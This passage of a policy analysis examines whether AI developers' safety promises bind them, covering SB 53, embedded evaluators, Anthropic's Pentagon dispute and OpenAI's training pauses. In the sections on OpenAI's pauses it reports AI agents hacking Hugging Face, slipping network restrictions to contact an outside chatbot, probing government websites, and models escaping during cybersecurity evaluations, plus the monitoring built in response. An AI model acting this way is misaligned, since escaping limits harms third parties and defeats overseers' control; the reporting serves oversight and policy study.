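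Anthropic limited what the law could enforce in another way. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. But the attorney general could argue that it is, because the statute defines a framework broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave reasons unrelated to SB 53, and there is no good evidence that the law caused the change.

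Defenders of SB 53 reply that a company can no longer weaken its rules quietly. It has to publish both the new text and its reasons, and a materially misleading justification could itself violate the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, under which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which rules will work, and that the disclosures will provide evidence for better laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee, worked on the report before joining the company's management.

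The reply is partly persuasive. OpenAI's pledge of computing power seems to have lapsed without an announcement, whereas a company that changes its framework now has to leave a public record. If several companies dropped the same test within a year, legislators could notice and require the test by law. But publicity deters a company only if someone will punish it for retreating, and Anthropic openly explained its February reversal without suffering much visible damage. The notice may also come after the model is on sale.

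Legislators could make it harder for developers to weaken their safety rules by requiring, say, 90 days' public notice before a looser version took effect. They could also require a few minimum promises, such as an outside test before each release, so that developers couldn't avoid liability by promising very little.

### Who would notice a breach?

The attorney general can enforce a promise only after learning that a developer has broken it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and say how far outsiders took part, but it doesn't require them to involve outsiders. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, although it must explain the omissions where it can and keep the full text for five years.

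Two developers have voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

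OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay publication. An evaluator could refuse, but might agree if it hoped for further access.

An evaluator inside a company can notice things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as staff skipping a step or releasing a different version from the one they tested. In the earlier bond example, a switch of versions had a 0.5 chance of being discovered and a 0.38 chance of being penalised. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of discovery to 0.9, the chance of a penalty would rise to 0.68, but the expected penalty from a $1 million fine would still be only $680,000. The evaluators' reports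 are therefore likely to have more effect through publicity or suits by misled investors than through the fine.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been the company's contact for METR and another group, Redwood Research, during their review of the Hugging Face attack. The three dispute OpenAI's claim that they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies.

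Whatever the truth of that case, it exposes a gap in SB 53. The statute protects covered employees who report a violation to certain recipients, including the attorney general, but outside evaluators aren't among them. Adding approved evaluators, with suitable rules on secrecy, would make it safer for employees to speak to them. But no law requires either company to host evaluators, so a developer with something to hide can choose not to invite any.

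### Federal proposals to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies need to persuade a court. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

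On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a report by The Next Web, describes the bill and the reaction. The bill would let the government block a model, but only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be a more serious penalty than any fine in SB 53, though the government might rarely have enough evidence in time. The draft wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

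The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The final wording matters because a federal law could keep the states' fines as a minimum or abolish them.

The White House has favoured voluntary promises. In the autumn, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the Trump administration to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits, in what Duball describes as a nonbinding framework. If Congress replaced SB 53 with such promises, a developer could break its own safety framework without violating any law specifically against doing so. Regulators and investors would then have to show that the developer had deceived someone.

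## Have developers kept safety promises when it cost them money?

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for breaking the developer's own safety rules, so a developer that gives up much more than that to keep a promise must have a reason other than the fine. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without limits, and it kept a powerful model called Mythos off general sale. OpenAI twice stopped training its newest models.

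### The two restrictions Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

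In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do for surveillance. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

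On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government and defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

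The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work that had nothing to do with defence. On the morning of 4 March, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed to say that "we are very close here". The formal letter arrived that day and was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

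G, the gain from breaking a promise in the earlier inequality, usually comes from customers. Here the government created most of it by threatening Anthropic with a loss that the company could avoid by dropping the restrictions. If Anthropic had posted a bond that it would forfeit for dropping them, doing so would have been more expensive, but the bond couldn't have protected the company from a compulsory order.

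### What the refusal cost

Losing the agreement itself would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of its revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*.

The wider ban threatened much more of Anthropic's revenue. The company told the district court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, reducing its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

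These figures come from Anthropic, which needed to show harm to win its case. They are also somewhat at odds with Amodei's assurance to customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, though he was describing the letter and not Hegseth's broader order. By the time the company filed confidentially for its share offering, its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. The refusal clearly didn't cripple the company, though its revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

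### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, but argued that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

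A federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the other designation and in April refused to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a military at war. On 25 September it upheld the designation, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down in the middle of an operation. They rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

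As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers. MeriTalk described much the same split after the first rulings in April. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

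If the September decision stands, other developers will know that the government may lawfully exclude a supplier that insists on restrictions like these. That would make such promises more expensive to keep and perhaps less likely to appear in other companies' contracts.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to news reports that week. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order.

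Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the deal reflected two similar principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI also agreed to let the department use its technology for all lawful purposes. It said the contract held the department to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time. After criticism, it promised more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

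In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business he had lost, but the two companies had accepted different terms. He objected that existing law permitted too much, and a contract that relies on existing law doesn't address that objection.

### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model called Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws. Axios reports that some of these flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of selling it to everyone.

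The government had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it soon became interested in Mythos. Amodei discussed the system with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports cited in Lin's ruling said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting Mythos, but probably less than it appears. Customers already wanted more computing power than the company could supply, so chips that weren't running Mythos could earn money running other models. Suppose a group of chips earns $100 an hour running an existing model and would earn $130 running Mythos. Keeping Mythos off the market then costs Anthropic $30 an hour, not $130.

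It is also doubtful that Anthropic was keeping a promise. In February it had dropped its commitment to pause, and its prospectus describes release decisions as case by case. Sharma notes that, according to the filing, a team first analyses how each model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Management makes that decision, though the trustees reportedly advised on this one. The restriction was cautious, but the company remained free to decide differently next time.

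### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI made its first pause after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

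When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its automated monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new procedures require staff to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for this.

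A smaller escape caused the second pause. On 20 September an agent assigned to look up information got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside OpenAI. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

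This time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest generation of models, along with any tool use by them, while ChatGPT and its service for software developers kept running. It abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one. The pause lasted until 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Training of its most advanced models now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

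OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. It described full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI had introduced its own safety cases.

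OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. If a month's head start was worth $1 billion, as the example of a testing bond assumed, 25 days of paused training would have cost OpenAI about $830 million if the pause delayed its releases by as long. The delay may have been shorter, since staff could do other work during the pause.

Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, but by late September it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had escaped during evaluations run with outside partners. The two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

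### Why the companies accepted these costs

| Decision | Known price | Who decided | Did a formal device force it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its two military restrictions | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and billions more by Anthropic's estimate | Amodei announced it; no board vote is publicly known | No |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Undisclosed sales | Management | No |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks of training on its latest models, and longer for its largest run | Management, as far as is known | Partly: its framework required safeguards at the "Critical" level, and California law requires it to follow the framework |
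| OpenAI's second pause | 11 days and an abandoned training run | Management, as far as is known | Possibly, for the same reason |

Principle best explains why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, because other developers faced the same demand and accepted it. Anthropic knew on 24 February what Hegseth was threatening, and refused two days later. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have agreed before the deadline, or at least accepted wording like OpenAI's.

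But giving way would have been damaging too. In January, Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he had repeated the argument to the New York Times. Backing down a few weeks later would have embarrassed him in front of his safety-minded staff. Even employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In Fearon's terms, Amodei had tied his own hands by speaking publicly, whether or not he meant to.

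The refusal may also have pleased some customers, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend. Anthropic probably hadn't counted on this. But it may have expected to win in court, which would make the refusal a smaller financial risk than Hegseth's threat suggested.

Legal exposure and self-protection better explain OpenAI's pauses. If the company had carried on after the Hugging Face attack and its agents had hacked another business, a court could easily have called it reckless. Attorneys general were already asking questions. Almost any company might have paused, so the pauses reveal less about OpenAI's principles than the refusal does about Anthropic's. They are still useful evidence that a leading developer can stop training for a few weeks without collapsing. Axios reports that signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" thought no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

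The Mythos decision falls in between. A wide release could have helped criminals attack hospitals or banks and led to lawsuits, while the restricted release brought Anthropic publicity and better relations with parts of the government. All four possible motives favored restricting the release, so it's hard to say how much each one mattered.

Anthropic's record is also less consistent than the Pentagon dispute suggests. On 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, it published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. Its leaders may be willing to give up revenue to keep a promise, but not their position among the leading developers. The military restrictions drove away customers, but a long pause could have let competitors overtake the company. Its leaders would answer that they need to stay among the leaders to make AI safer, and they may be right. But if this interpretation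 is correct, outsiders should expect them to keep promises that threaten only revenue more reliably than promises that threaten their position.

### What a new chief executive inherits

No formal mechanism forced Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon, so its refusal is evidence about Amodei and his colleagues but very little evidence about whoever replaces them. A new chief executive could accept "all lawful uses", and the Americans whom the surveillance ban was meant to protect would have no contract under which to sue.

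A successor would also inherit the reputation Amodei earned. Customers and staff might keep trusting the company for some time after its leaders stopped deserving that trust, and a new chief executive under pressure could benefit from it while quietly loosening the terms.

Google's history suggests that a company may drop a safety promise even when its leader stays the same. In October 2018, a few months after publishing a list of AI uses it would not pursue, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some required government certifications. Sundar Pichai was chief executive both then and in 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons, but the market and the politics around him had changed.

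### The contracts that make delay expensive

Developers have signed contracts that make delay expensive. Anthropic's prospectus discloses $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Rijo puts Anthropic's computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion, which may overlap with the leases. Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it has a new model to sell.

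Some of Anthropic's financing also depends on growth. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published agreement. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash as rent for Anthropic's chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash.

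These contracts do much better on the five tests than developers' safety promises. The sums are enormous, and a missed payment or revenue target is easy to recognise. The lender or landlord has a strong reason to enforce the contract, and Anthropic can't change the terms on its own. A manager choosing between a promised safety test and a revenue target would know exactly how much missing the target would cost.

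Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can add a softer kind of pressure by selling their shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would erase $15 billion of shareholders' wealth. The company itself wouldn't lose that money, but employees and founders who own stock would bear part of the loss.

### What a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic

Sharma suggests that a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Anthropic hasn't published such a model, but its disclosures allow a rough one, on these assumptions:

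1. Anthropic delays one major model by 90 days and continues to sell its existing ones.
2. Without the new model, its revenue runs at $47 billion a year, or $11.6 billion over the 90 days.
3. It saves nothing on computing, because it has already committed to pay for the chips, and it finds no other profitable use for the spare capacity.
4. The new model would have added 10%, 20% or 40% to revenue during those 90 days.
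5. Customers who account for none, 2.5% or 10% of yearly revenue leave for a competitor and stay away for a year.
6. In the high estimate only, Anthropic misses Google's targets and pays 3 percentage points more for a year to raise the $30 billion elsewhere. It also pays 13% instead of 9% on all $42 billion of Broadcom notes for a year.

| Cost of the delay | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
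| Sales the new model would have added | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Customers who leave for a year | Nothing | $1.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| More expensive financing | Nothing | Nothing | $2.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.2 billion** | **$3.5 billion** | **$11.9 billion** |

The middle figure is about $1.2 billion a month, close to the $1 billion assumed for the testing bond. It could be too low, because Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly and the $47 billion figure dates from mid-2026. The third assumption could make it too high, because a company short of computing power could probably use the spare chips to serve more customers with its existing models. The high estimate for financing is deliberately pessimistic. Anthropic will issue the Broadcom notes over time, and a delayed launch wouldn't necessarily start a Breach Period.

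The table leaves out the computing bill because Anthropic would owe it with or without the delay. But that bill determines whether the company could get through the delay. The $70.7 billion that Zinner reported as due in the 12 months after September 2026 comes to $17.4 billion over an average 90 days. Revenue of $11.6 billion wouldn't cover that, even before salaries. Anthropic can pay part of the difference in Broadcom notes and the rest from money it has raised, so it wouldn't run out of cash immediately. But it would have to explain to investors and lenders why its best model wasn't on sale, and it would need them to stay patient.

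In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could make that promise easier to check by setting aside a reserve of, say, $3.5 billion to spend only during a safety delay, and by asking Google to extend Anthropic's revenue targets whenever an outside evaluator confirmed that a delay was for safety. Google might agree because it is a large shareholder in Anthropic, though it also sells competing models.
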